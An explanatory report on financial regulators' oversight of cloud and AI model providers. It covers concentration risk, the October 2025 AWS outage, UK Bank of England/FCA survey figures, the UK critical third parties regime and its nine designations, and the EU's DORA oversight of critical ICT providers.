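# Designating AI and cloud providers as critical to the financial system

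## Why a shared supplier can endanger the financial system

Banks, insurers and payment companies increasingly rent computing power, storage and software over a network from a few cloud providers. They have begun to buy artificial intelligence the same way, from companies that develop AI models and sell access to them. Financial regulators have traditionally had little direct authority over either kind of supplier, but they can gain it through designation, a formal decision that a company or activity is important enough to the financial system for regulators to oversee it directly. The United Kingdom has a regime for "critical third parties", the European Union has one under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and proposals in the United States would use the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs.

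The case for designation rests on concentration risk, the danger of many firms depending on the same few suppliers. Its severity depends partly on operational resilience (the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to services) and partly on substitutability (how quickly and cheaply a customer could replace a supplier).

### How banks reach a cloud or a model

A bank that uses a cloud provider runs some of its software, perhaps its mobile app or fraud checks, on the provider's machines. To use an AI model, the bank can contract directly with the model's provider or get the same model through a cloud provider. Amazon's cloud, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models, and Microsoft's offers OpenAI's. The bank can also buy a finished product, such as a tool that summarises loan files, whose maker sends each file to another company's model in the background. The model provider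 often rents its own computing from a cloud provider.

A bank can contract with three suppliers and still have a single point of failure if all three rely on the same underlying model or cloud service. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) makes this point about British firms and their software suppliers. A list of the bank's own contracts would not reveal the shared dependency.

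Regulators have usually handled this risk by supervising the bank. The bank picks its suppliers, checks them, writes exit plans, and answers to the regulator if something goes wrong. American bank regulators have some power to examine companies that perform services for banks, but in general no one examines a supplier on behalf of all its customers. Each bank sees only its own contract, so it does not know how many competitors the same outage would disrupt, and it has no commercial reason to pay for protecting them.

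That approach persists. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported for Reuters in October that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) were pressing banks for better recovery plans. Although the concerns included dependence on outside technology companies, the regulators directed these questions to the banks.

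### An invented example: ten banks and one cloud

Suppose ten banks each run their own data centre, and each data centre fails independently on 1 day in 100. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is (1/100)^10, or 1 in 10^20, so we wouldn't expect it to happen even once in the age of the universe.

Now all ten banks move to one cloud, which fails on 1 day in 1,000. Each bank is down a tenth as often as before, and the group's expected downtime drops from about 37 bank-days a year to fewer than 4. But when the cloud fails, roughly once every three years, all ten banks go down together.

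Each bank, looking only at its own figures, is right to move to the shared supplier. Whether this is an improvement for the financial system depends on how much more harm failures do when they happen together. When one bank is down, its customers can often pay with another bank's card, and the other banks can work around it. When all ten are down, customers have no other bank to use, wages do not arrive, and people who cannot see their balances may begin to doubt them. Ten failures at once can therefore do far more than ten times the damage of one.

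The example omits several facts, most of which favour the cloud. Large cloud providers divide their machines into regions so that a fault in one need not spread to the others, and a careful bank can use several regions. Banks can also keep backups elsewhere. Many failures are partial, stopping only one service or slowing everything for an hour. The ten private data centres would not have been fully independent either, since they would have shared power grids, telecoms networks and a lot of software. The true gap between the two arrangements is therefore much smaller than 10^20 against 1,000, though it is in the same direction.

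### The outage of 20 October 2025

A milder version happened to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to Amazon, the trouble began in its Northern Virginia region, in the automated system that maintains the address records for a widely used database service. Two copies of a process updated the same record at nearly the same time. One applied an out-of-date plan, and the other then deleted that plan as obsolete. This left the record empty, so software could not look up the database's address.

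Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then other Amazon services that relied on the database had also failed, including the one that starts new virtual servers. Full recovery took about 15 hours from the first fault. Customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which all belong to one British group, had trouble reaching their accounts. So did users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the broker Robinhood and the payment app Venmo.

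The outage did not become a financial crisis, and most banks stayed up. But a fault in Virginia interrupted banking in Britain, so the division of cloud services into regions is less reassuring than it might seem. Substitutability, the ability to switch suppliers, is no help in an outage that lasts 15 hours, because moving a bank's systems to another cloud takes months at the least. In short failures, the supplier's own resilience and the backups the bank has already built matter most. Substitutability matters more when a supplier fails for weeks or withdraws.

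### How far British firms depend on outside AI

The most detailed numbers come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

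The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), gives a baseline. The law firm CMS lists suppliers' shares for that year in its summary, *BoE/FCA*.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality AI systems that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems that firms rate as high-materiality | 16% | 7% |
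| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |

In 2022 the third-party share of all systems was 17%. The regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between rounds, which limits direct comparison. The cloud row is even less comparable, because the 2026 figure combines relationships with cloud and computing providers. That figure also counts every relationship equally, regardless of how much a firm would lose if one failed.

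The 53% figure depends on how firms rate the materiality of their own systems (low, medium or high), and two banks could rate the same tool differently. High-materiality systems have also shrunk as a share of all AI systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Multiplying that share by the third-party share shows that systems both highly material and bought from outside made up about 4% of all AI systems in 2026, down from nearly 6% in 2024. But there were more high-materiality systems in 2026 than in 2024, and a larger share of them came from third parties, which implies that the number of third-party high-materiality systems rose by at least half. Some of that increase may reflect which firms answered. Use is also very uneven, with ten firms accounting for 43% of all reported systems and almost half of firms having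 ten or fewer.

Firms' limited knowledge of these systems is arguably more troubling than the number they have. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for the AI they built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contract terms. Critical third-party dependencies were a high or severe concern today for 40% of respondents, and 63% expected them to be within one to three years.

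The 2024 survey is the better guide to AI models. The three most-used model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, compared with 73% for cloud. That suggests the market for models is less concentrated, but the comparison is less certain than it looks because a firm that buys a finished product may not count the company that supplies the model inside it.

Supervisors elsewhere have less information. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI adoption, with gaps in their data and no common definitions. Its case study of the generative AI supply chain examined how critical, concentrated and replaceable the suppliers were.

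### How an AI model provider could do harm

An AI model provider could harm the financial system through an outage or withdrawal of its model, through a flaw or breach that reaches every user, or through a model that works well but leads many firms to the same decision. These risks, often grouped together as "AI concentration", call for different remedies, and an operational resilience regime is suited to only some of them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the system as a whole, made a similar distinction in its April 2025 analysis of AI. It treated cyber threats and dependence on AI suppliers separately from the use of AI in banks' own decisions and in financial markets.

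AI models can suffer outages, as cloud services do. If a model stops responding, the fraud checks or customer service built on it stop too, unless the bank has a fallback. The withdrawal of a model is slower but in some ways harder to handle. A provider may retire a model, or a government may restrict who can use it, and the bank then has to test its systems again because the replacement will not behave identically. TechUK, a British technology trade association, wants contracts to cover this possibility, Business Quarter reports. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risk across the financial system, warned in July 2026 that the concentration of top AI companies outside the EU creates "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks", according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). Under a resilience regime, regulators can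 deal with much of the outage problem by making suppliers test their recovery plans and report incidents. They can also ask for an orderly exit, but they would struggle to make a foreign company keep selling a model that its own government had restricted.

Flaws and breaches have become the most urgent concern for the authorities. In July 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) set out three scenarios for what advanced AI could do to cyber security in finance, and shared suppliers cause trouble in every one:

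- In the best case, defenders keep ahead of attackers, partly by using AI to find and fix weaknesses. But firms may come to rely on a handful of AI providers for that defence, which the Bank describes as a possible new channel of concentration risk.
- In the middle case, large firms cope and smaller shared suppliers do not. A break-in at one of them, or a precautionary shutdown, disrupts several institutions at once.
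- In the worst case, known but unfixed weaknesses pile up across the sector, attackers exploit the same ones at many firms, and suppliers cannot support all their affected customers at the same time.

Repairs carry risk too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month with the help of such tools, about 20 times its usual rate. Every fix changes working software, and hurried changes cause outages, so the Bank expects more operational disruption in all three scenarios, even if no attack succeeds. The Bank of England's next *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat and linked recent AI developments to deeper interconnection "through common technologies and providers".

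Resilience rules fit this problem fairly well when the flaw is a security hole, but less well when a secure, available model is wrong, for instance because it underestimates the risk of a certain kind of loan. An overseer who checks only uptime and security would miss this kind of error. In April 2025, the Bank raised the possibility that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misprice credit in the same way.

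Similar decisions by many firms fall even further outside resilience rules. If enough investment firms consult the same model, they may all sell the same asset at the same time, even though every server is running normally. ECB research from November 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), found that a common technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different purposes.

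For now this danger seems to lie mostly in the future. In July the Bank of England judged that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance rather than for fully autonomous trading. DIGIT reports that in the October survey, 80% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on a simulated market in which AI agents manage portfolios, to see how they behave together. If it finds a problem, the remedies would probably lie in market safeguards and in how firms test their models, and designating the supplier would do little.

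### Objections to designation

British and American regulators both hold that a bank can outsource a task but not the responsibility for it. The UK Treasury argued in 2022 that enforcing this rule is not enough, because no single firm can manage the risk a supplier poses to the whole sector. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, makes the same case, warning that one supplier's failure can spread widely when thousands of firms use it. The argument is convincing because in the ten-bank example every bank did its job properly and the joint failure still became possible. Direct oversight of suppliers need not relieve banks of responsibility. Under the UK regime, as Wraight notes, firms keep their own duties of due diligence and contingency planning.

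Banks might read designation as an official seal of approval and check the supplier less carefully. To address this concern, UK regulators barred designated suppliers from presenting their status as an endorsement. Designation is also legally distinct from authorisation, the licence that a bank itself needs. Both answers are sound in law, but they reduce the problem without removing it, because banks could still rely on designation in practice. Four in five firms already lean on vendors' assurances and contracts for third-party AI, and a purchasing department could treat the regulator's oversight of a supplier as one more assurance.

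Another objection is that new duties may protect large suppliers from smaller rivals, because large suppliers can afford compliance departments. TechUK has made a related argument about banks' own checks, saying that duplicated assessments make it harder for small developers to sell to regulated firms. The usual reply is that designation applies only to the largest suppliers, so small ones avoid the cost, and that a central examination might even spare banks some duplicate work. This reply holds only while smaller suppliers remain exempt. The Bank of England has already raised the question of what resilience to expect from important suppliers below the threshold for designation, and the question matters because problems spread through smaller shared suppliers in the Bank's own middle scenario. Extending the rules to these suppliers would close a real gap, but the objection about cost would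 then apply again.

Doubts about regulators' expertise come partly from the authorities themselves. The ECB research called for changes to supervisory capabilities alongside stronger oversight of critical providers. The European Systemic Risk Board urged the EU to build its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy" in AI, as PYMNTS reports. Regulators used to examining balance sheets may well find it hard to judge a data centre's failover design, let alone a frontier model. But firms now do this checking themselves, and only a quarter of them claim deep knowledge of the AI they buy. A regulator with a legal right to information and the budget to hire outside specialists could plausibly do better than most individual firms.

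The last objection is that oversight does not make the cloud market less concentrated. TechUK emphasises competition, and contracts and system designs that let firms change supplier. Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister who spoke at the launch of techUK's November 2026 paper, also linked supplier choice to resilience. Supporters of designation can accept that oversight leaves concentration unchanged, because their aim is to make shared failures rarer and shorter.

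The invented banks show what oversight and competition can each do. Suppose oversight halves the cloud's failure rate, to 1 day in 2,000. All ten banks still fail together, but each fails half as often. Suppose instead that five banks move to a second, independent cloud that also fails on 1 day in 1,000. All ten now fail together on only 1 day in a million. Each bank still fails as often as before, and days on which five banks fail are about twice as common as total failure used to be. Competition therefore does much more than oversight to prevent total failure, but less to protect the ordinary customer. The second cloud helps only if it is independent, which it would not be for any service that uses the same AI model on both clouds.

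## The United Kingdom: the critical third parties regime

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the financial sector's dependence on outside suppliers in 2017, and on cloud providers in particular in 2018. By 2021 it had concluded that this dependence could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators gained more direct oversight. Parliament responded with section 18 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*, which inserted sections 312L to 312W into the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the main British statute on financial regulation. The Treasury has been able to designate suppliers as critical third parties (CTPs) since 29 August 2023. It first did so in July 2026, and by early December it had designated nine companies, none of which is mainly a developer of AI models.

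### How a supplier becomes a critical third party

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, normally start the case for designating a supplier. *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains how they choose candidates. They look at concentration, meaning how many firms use a supplier and how much those firms matter to the system. They also look at materiality, meaning whether a failure could spread through the financial services that rely on the supplier, and how fast. They may also consider how easily the supplier could be replaced and whether it has direct access to firms' data and other assets. A service does not qualify just because one bank can't do without it. The regulators tend to leave out suppliers whose resilience they, or another authority with comparable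 rules, already supervise.

The Treasury makes the decision. Under section 312L it may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must have regard to two factors:

- how material the services are to anyone's delivery of "essential activities, services or operations", wherever these take place ("essential" means essential to the UK economy, or to the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system);
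- "the number and type" of financial firms that the supplier serves.

This test is broad. It has no threshold for size or market share, and a threat to confidence is enough without a threat to stability. The word "could" means that the threat need only be possible. The test does not depend on the kind of technology, so an AI model provider can qualify on the same terms as a cloud provider.

Before designating a supplier, the Treasury must consult the three regulators, give the supplier written notice and consider its response. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for this process, usually three for the supplier to respond and up to three more for a decision. The Treasury then designates the supplier through regulations, which neither House of Parliament debates or approves. It can do this without a recommendation from the regulators,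 and it can remove the designation later.

The regulations name a company, but oversight concentrates on particular services. When the Treasury designates a supplier, it sends the company a letter listing which of its services count as systemic, and nearly all the duties that follow depend on that list. The regulators review the list from time to time.

### What a designated supplier must do

The three regulators published their rules in November 2024, in three versions with identical effect. The rules have been in force since 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury designates it. The version from the Bank of England (2024) opens with six "Fundamental Rules". A CTP must:

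1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. act with due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. deal openly and cooperatively with each regulator, and disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

Rules 1 to 5 cover only "systemic third party services", which are those whose failure could meet the statutory test. Rule 6 covers every service the company provides to financial firms. The eight resilience requirements and the duties on testing and incidents apply only to systemic services.

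| Resilience requirement | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint a contact for the regulators, set clear roles, learn from incidents and tests |
| Risk management | Identify, monitor and manage risks to the service |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from its own suppliers, and take reasonable steps to make the essential ones cooperate with regulators |
| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to keep the underlying technology resilient, and test its defences regularly |
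| Change management | Assess, test and approve every change before making it |
| Mapping | Within 12 months of designation, document the people, suppliers and technology behind the service and how they depend on one another |
| Incident management | Set a maximum tolerable level of disruption, and have an incident playbook within 12 months |
| Termination | Prepare for an orderly end to the service, including the return of customers' data |

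A CTP must regularly test whether it could keep each systemic service within its maximum tolerable disruption in a "severe but plausible" scenario. It must also rehearse its incident playbook with a representative sample of its financial customers within 12 months of being designated, and at least every two years after that. It must give the regulators an interim self-assessment within three months of designation and a full one every year after that. Customers of a systemic service are entitled to the test results and a redacted copy of the annual self-assessment.

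If a serious incident occurs, the supplier must send a first report to the regulators and affected firms "as soon as is practicable", giving the expected recovery time and, if known, the cause. It must send an update after any significant change and a final report on root causes and remedies once the incident is over. The rules set no deadline in hours. They apply wherever the supplier carries out the service, so it would have to report a fault in Virginia that seriously disrupted a systemic service to British banks.

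Suppliers won several concessions as the regulators wrote these rules. According to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the regulators' joint response to their consultation, suppliers wanted to rely on their existing tests and certificates, while financial firms wanted more accountability from them. Before these concessions, the draft rules applied all six Fundamental Rules to every service a CTP provides to financial firms and required a playbook test every year. The draft guidance also expected a supplier, where possible, to make its maximum tolerable disruption compatible with the limits that banks set for their own services.

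The regulators dropped that last expectation, which seems the most important of the three changes. If a bank can tolerate four hours without payments and its cloud provider sets its own limit at twelve, the bank will know about the gap because the provider must disclose its limit, but the bank has to find a way to close it.

### Strong powers, but no fines

The regulators can demand information from a CTP and from the rest of its corporate group, which matters because several of the designated companies are subsidiaries of American groups. They can commission a report from an outside expert at the CTP's expense, appoint investigators and, with a warrant, enter premises. They can also direct a CTP to take or stop an action, with immediate effect if necessary. A CTP that follows a direction in good faith is immune from claims for damages if the direction aims to contain a threat to the financial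 system. For example, a cloud provider that shut down a hacked service under such a direction would not owe damages to the banks it cut off.

When a CTP breaks the rules or ignores a direction, the regulators can censure it publicly. They can also bar it from serving financial firms, bar those firms from using it, or attach conditions to the service. The CTP can challenge any of these decisions before a tribunal.

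The sanctions in sections 312Q and 312R do not include fines. Two respondents to the FCA's consultation on enforcement objected to this, and the regulators confirmed in their 2024 response that the Act gives them no power to fine a CTP. Parliament also excluded CTPs from the part of the 2000 Act that lets people sue for damages over breaches of regulators' rules, so a bank that loses money in an outage has to rely on its contract.

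A ban is the heaviest sanction, but the regulators may use it only if they are satisfied that it will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Treasury designates a company because losing its services could threaten either, so it is hard to imagine a regulator ordering British banks to stop using Amazon's cloud. A ban on new contracts, or conditions on one troublesome service, would be easier to justify. In practice the regulators will probably rely on directions, publicity and the supplier's wish to stay on good terms with them. That may be enough for companies that want to sell to banks, but the regulators have few options between a public rebuke and a drastic order.

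### The dispute over delay

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, thought the government was far too slow to use these powers. After the Amazon outage of October 2025, the committee raised the matter in letters and at a hearing on 4 November. Lucy Rigby, then the minister for financial services, told the hearing that she expected the first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025).

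In its report of 20 January 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the committee called on the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026. It also asked the Financial Policy Committee to use its formal power of recommendation if the Treasury kept delaying. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, complained of Treasury "inertia". *Treasury moves to regulate cloud providers*, published by mallowstreet, reports that she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI-related incident.

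The committee published the official replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), came from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability. She rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. She pointed to its surveys, its work with industry on dependence on outside model providers, and its plans to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests. On designation, she wrote that Treasury officials were still gathering evidence. She also confirmed that an AI supplier could become a CTP if a failure of its services would pose risks to financial stability.

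The committee had the stronger argument on cloud, though the delay was shorter than it looks. Designation would have achieved little before January 2025, because no rules were in force. The first designations came 18 months later, three times as long as the Treasury's guidance allows for a typical case, even though the importance of Amazon and Microsoft to British banks was well known. Faster designation would probably not have prevented the October outage, because even a supplier designated on the first possible day would have had until January 2026 to finish its mapping and its playbook. It would, however, have given the regulators and affected banks a right to prompt incident reports.

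The Bank had a stronger case on AI. Breeden reported that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, although she expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". If that was right, a company that only develops AI models would have struggled to meet the statutory test in April. But the designation process is meant to take about six months and took 18 for the most obvious candidates, so it could easily fall behind a technology that firms adopt within a year.

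### The nine designated companies

The Treasury made the first regulations on 8 July 2026 and they took effect on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers*. The Treasury announced five more designations on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

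| Company designated | Known in finance for | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud and software | July |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud | July |
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud | July |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud and databases | July |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments | November |
| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data and terminals | November |
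| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payments software | November |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Processing of trades and investor communications | November |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payments processing | November |

AWS had told customers in advance that it was preparing on the assumption that it would be designated, and all four companies in the July round made supportive statements. The EU already oversees some of the same corporate groups, and the British and European authorities have agreed to cooperate. After the November announcement, Bloomberg's European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key".

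The July round covered general infrastructure, while the November companies supply more specialised services. A failure at Form3, for instance, would interrupt payments but leave most of a bank's other systems running. Designated companies may also depend on one another. Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once to guard against the failure of any one, so its own suppliers may well include companies that the Treasury designated in July.

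The Treasury describes the regime as a rolling programme with no legal limit on the number of designations, but expects the total to stay small. The committee welcomed the July round. *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the committee also said the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms as the use of AI expands. This was a milder request than the committee had made in January. By early December the Treasury had done what the committee asked on cloud but not on AI, unless one counts Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models as well as renting out computing.

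### Who pays for the oversight

The regulators have not yet decided how to recover their costs. On 24 November they asked for views on the charging principles, the measure on which to base fees, the fee model and the method of calculation. The discussion is a chapter in the FCA's consultation on fees for 2027/28 and is open until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

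The regulators are also asking CTPs how much they earn from systemic services, and they want the same figures from any other company that thinks it is likely to be designated. An AI developer has little reason to identify itself as a likely candidate. If the fees are eventually based on this income, suppliers will also have a financial reason to argue that few of their services are systemic.

The sums are probably modest for companies of this size. In 2024 the regulators estimated the regime's net benefit to the UK at between £5 million and £62 million a year, using what they called conservative estimates of the benefits. For comparison, they cited past incidents at the Royal Bank of Scotland, Tesco's bank and TSB that cost between £22.7 million and £387.5 million each. Each incident involved a single bank, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of a failure that affects many banks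 at once.

### Whether the regime covers AI services

HM Treasury's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), confirms that oversight applies only to systemic services, but it does not list those services or mention AI. The same is true of the regulators' statement, the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These documents therefore don't show whether the Treasury's letter to Amazon covers the service through which banks use Anthropic's Claude, or whether its letter to Microsoft covers the OpenAI models Microsoft offers.

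Banks are better informed, because a critical third party (CTP) must tell each customer the maximum tolerable disruption for every systemic service that customer buys. More openness would not need a change in the law, because the rules already allow a CTP to tell the public which of its services are systemic, as long as it does so fairly and does not present designation as an endorsement.

If a cloud provider's AI service is systemic, the rules also affect the model's developer indirectly. The developer would seem to be a "key nth-party provider", which the rules define as a business in a critical third party's (CTP's) supply chain that is essential to a systemic service. The cloud provider would then have to take reasonable steps to make the developer cooperate and give the regulators access to relevant information. But the regulators could not direct or sanction the developer itself, because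 those powers apply only to CTPs.

The rules might also cover some bad answers from AI models. They define disruption to include a service "not performing as intended", which arguably describes a model that suddenly starts misjudging loans.

The regulators still have some access to an AI service that is not on the list. Fundamental Rule 6 applies to it, and the regulators have said they may ask a critical third party about a service that is not yet systemic but could become so "due to rapid adoption among firms". They can therefore watch the AI products of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they have no such routine access to an AI developer that the Treasury has not designated.

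Direct designation would solve that problem for a developer that sells to banks. The Treasury may not be able to designate a developer whose model reaches banks only inside other companies' products, because section 312L applies to a person "who provides services to" financial firms. The regulators may also have trouble identifying such a developer, because one of their main sources is what firms report about their own suppliers, which can miss the model inside a finished product.

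## The European Union: oversight of technology providers under DORA

The EU shares Britain's concern about suppliers that many financial firms rely on, but it uses a more mechanical test to designate them. DORA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since 17 January 2025. Most of it governs how banks, insurers and 18 other types of financial firm manage information and communications technology (ICT). It also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities (one each for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) designate a supplier as a critical ICT third-party provider (CTPP) and oversee it directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025. None is primarily an AI model provider, though officials expect some AI model providers to qualify.

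DORA addresses ICT failures in the financial sector, and third parties cause a third of them, according to the first annual report under the regulation (Walker, 2026).

### From a bank's register to a designation

Every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for ICT services. The authorities collect these registers and use them to work out which suppliers the sector depends on. Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria:

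- the systemic impact of a large failure, given how many firms the provider serves and how large they are;
- the systemic importance of those firms;
- their reliance on the provider for "critical or important functions", whether directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard the provider would be to replace.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step assessment. The first step is a numerical filter, and a provider must pass the test in every row.

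| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reach | Serves at least 10% of the firms of one type, and those customers hold at least 10% of that type's assets |
| Important banks | Serves one global systemically important bank, or three banks important within the EU or a member state, or one such bank with a score above 3,000 on the EU's scale |
| Other important firms | Serves one systemic exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three other systemic non-banks |
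| Lock-in | At least 10% of the firms of one type have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move |

Only services that support critical or important functions count towards designation. These are functions whose disruption would materially harm a firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A chatbot that helps staff draft emails would not count, even if many banks bought it.

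In the second step, the authorities use judgement. They consider how severe the loss of the service would be, whether the service depends on the same subcontractors, how much the customers depend on one another, how critical the service is to them, and whether real alternatives exist.

A hypothetical AI developer sells a model that screens payments for fraud, in an EU with 1,000 payment institutions holding €100 billion in assets. The developer serves 150 of them, or 15%, but these hold only €8 billion, or 8% of the assets, so it fails the reach test. It then wins one more institution as a customer, with €4 billion in assets. This raises its share to 15.1% of institutions and 12% of assets, and it passes the test. It also serves a global systemically important bank and a systemic clearing house, so it passes the next two tests.

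The 10% threshold in the lock-in test is a share of all 1,000 institutions, not just the developer's customers. At least 100 of its 151 customers, about two thirds, must therefore have no alternative or find it highly difficult to move. The required proportion falls as a provider's market share grows, from every customer at 10% of the market to one in five at 50%. This test could keep AI developers from being designated for longest, because a bank that can send its requests to a rival's model after a few weeks of testing may not call the move "highly difficult".

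A provider that the authorities assess as critical has six weeks from notification to submit a reasoned statement, and they can ask for more information after that. If they go ahead, oversight must start within a month of the notice of designation, and the provider must tell its financial customers. The authorities cannot designate:

- financial firms that supply ICT services to other financial firms;
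- providers already under oversight that supports the work of the EU's central banks;
- companies that mainly serve their own financial group;
- providers that work in only one member state, for firms active only there.

DORA has no exemption for AI developers or foreign companies. A provider that isn't on the list can apply to join it, and the authorities must decide within six months.

### How the oversight works

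One of the three authorities serves as Lead Overseer for each designated provider. The role goes to the authority whose firms account for the largest share of the total assets held by the provider's financial customers, so a supplier used mostly by big banks would normally go to the European Banking Authority.

1. The Lead Overseer assesses the provider's risks and draws up a yearly oversight plan for it.
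2. A joint examination team, with staff from the European and national authorities, does the work.
3. The team requests documents, questions staff and inspects premises.
4. Within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection, the Lead Overseer issues recommendations. These can cover security, contract terms and subcontracting, among other things.
5. The provider reports on what it has done about them.

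Providers pay fees in proportion to their turnover, which together cover the full cost of oversight. The oversight staff is small for the task. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at about 30 for the start of operations in 2026, or fewer than two for each designated provider.

Under DORA, the Lead Overseer assesses whether a provider has sound arrangements for security, governance, testing and incident handling. Unlike the British rulebook for suppliers, the regulation does not set resilience duties that a provider can breach. Banks, rather than their suppliers, report incidents.

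### What is binding

The provider must cooperate in good faith. It must supply the information the Lead Overseer demands, submit to investigations and inspections, and report on how it has responded to recommendations. If it fails to do so, the Lead Overseer must impose a periodic penalty, but only after at least 30 days have passed since the provider received notice of the requirement.

Under Article 35, the penalty runs daily until the provider complies, for up to six months. Each day's penalty can be at most 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. A provider with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would pay at most €1 million a day and about €180 million in total. That is roughly 0.5% of its annual turnover, which a large cloud company could afford.

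The Lead Overseer's recommendations are not binding, so it can't order a provider to fix a weakness. It can fine a provider for failing to supply information, cooperate with inspections or submit follow-up reports, but not for refusing to follow a recommendation. British regulators can order a critical supplier to act, but they can't fine it.

If a provider refuses a recommendation, pressure on it has to come through its customers. Article 42 gives a provider 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it will not. If it does not respond or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer publicly discloses this. Supervisors (the European Central Bank for the largest eurozone banks, national authorities for most other firms) then warn the firms that use the service, and those firms must account for the risk in their own risk management.

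If a supervisor thinks a bank has not dealt with the risk, it notifies the bank that it may intervene. As a last resort, it can then make the bank suspend some or all of its use of the service until the provider has dealt with the problem and, where necessary, make the bank end the contract. It must first weigh how serious the problem is against the disruption that suspension would cause. The same dilemma makes a British ban on Amazon's cloud hard to imagine. A partial suspension is more plausible, for example of one AI service that a bank can do without for a month.

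### Reach over American suppliers

Many of the most important suppliers are American. A bank may keep using a designated provider from outside the EU only if that provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. For the first list, that period ended in November 2026. The subsidiary gives the authorities a company under the jurisdiction of EU courts, but the provider does not have to move data or machines to Europe.

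The most serious criticism of DORA is that its reach outside the EU is too limited. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The systems that fail and the engineers who can repair them may be in the United States, for example in Virginia. The Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign authorities do not object.

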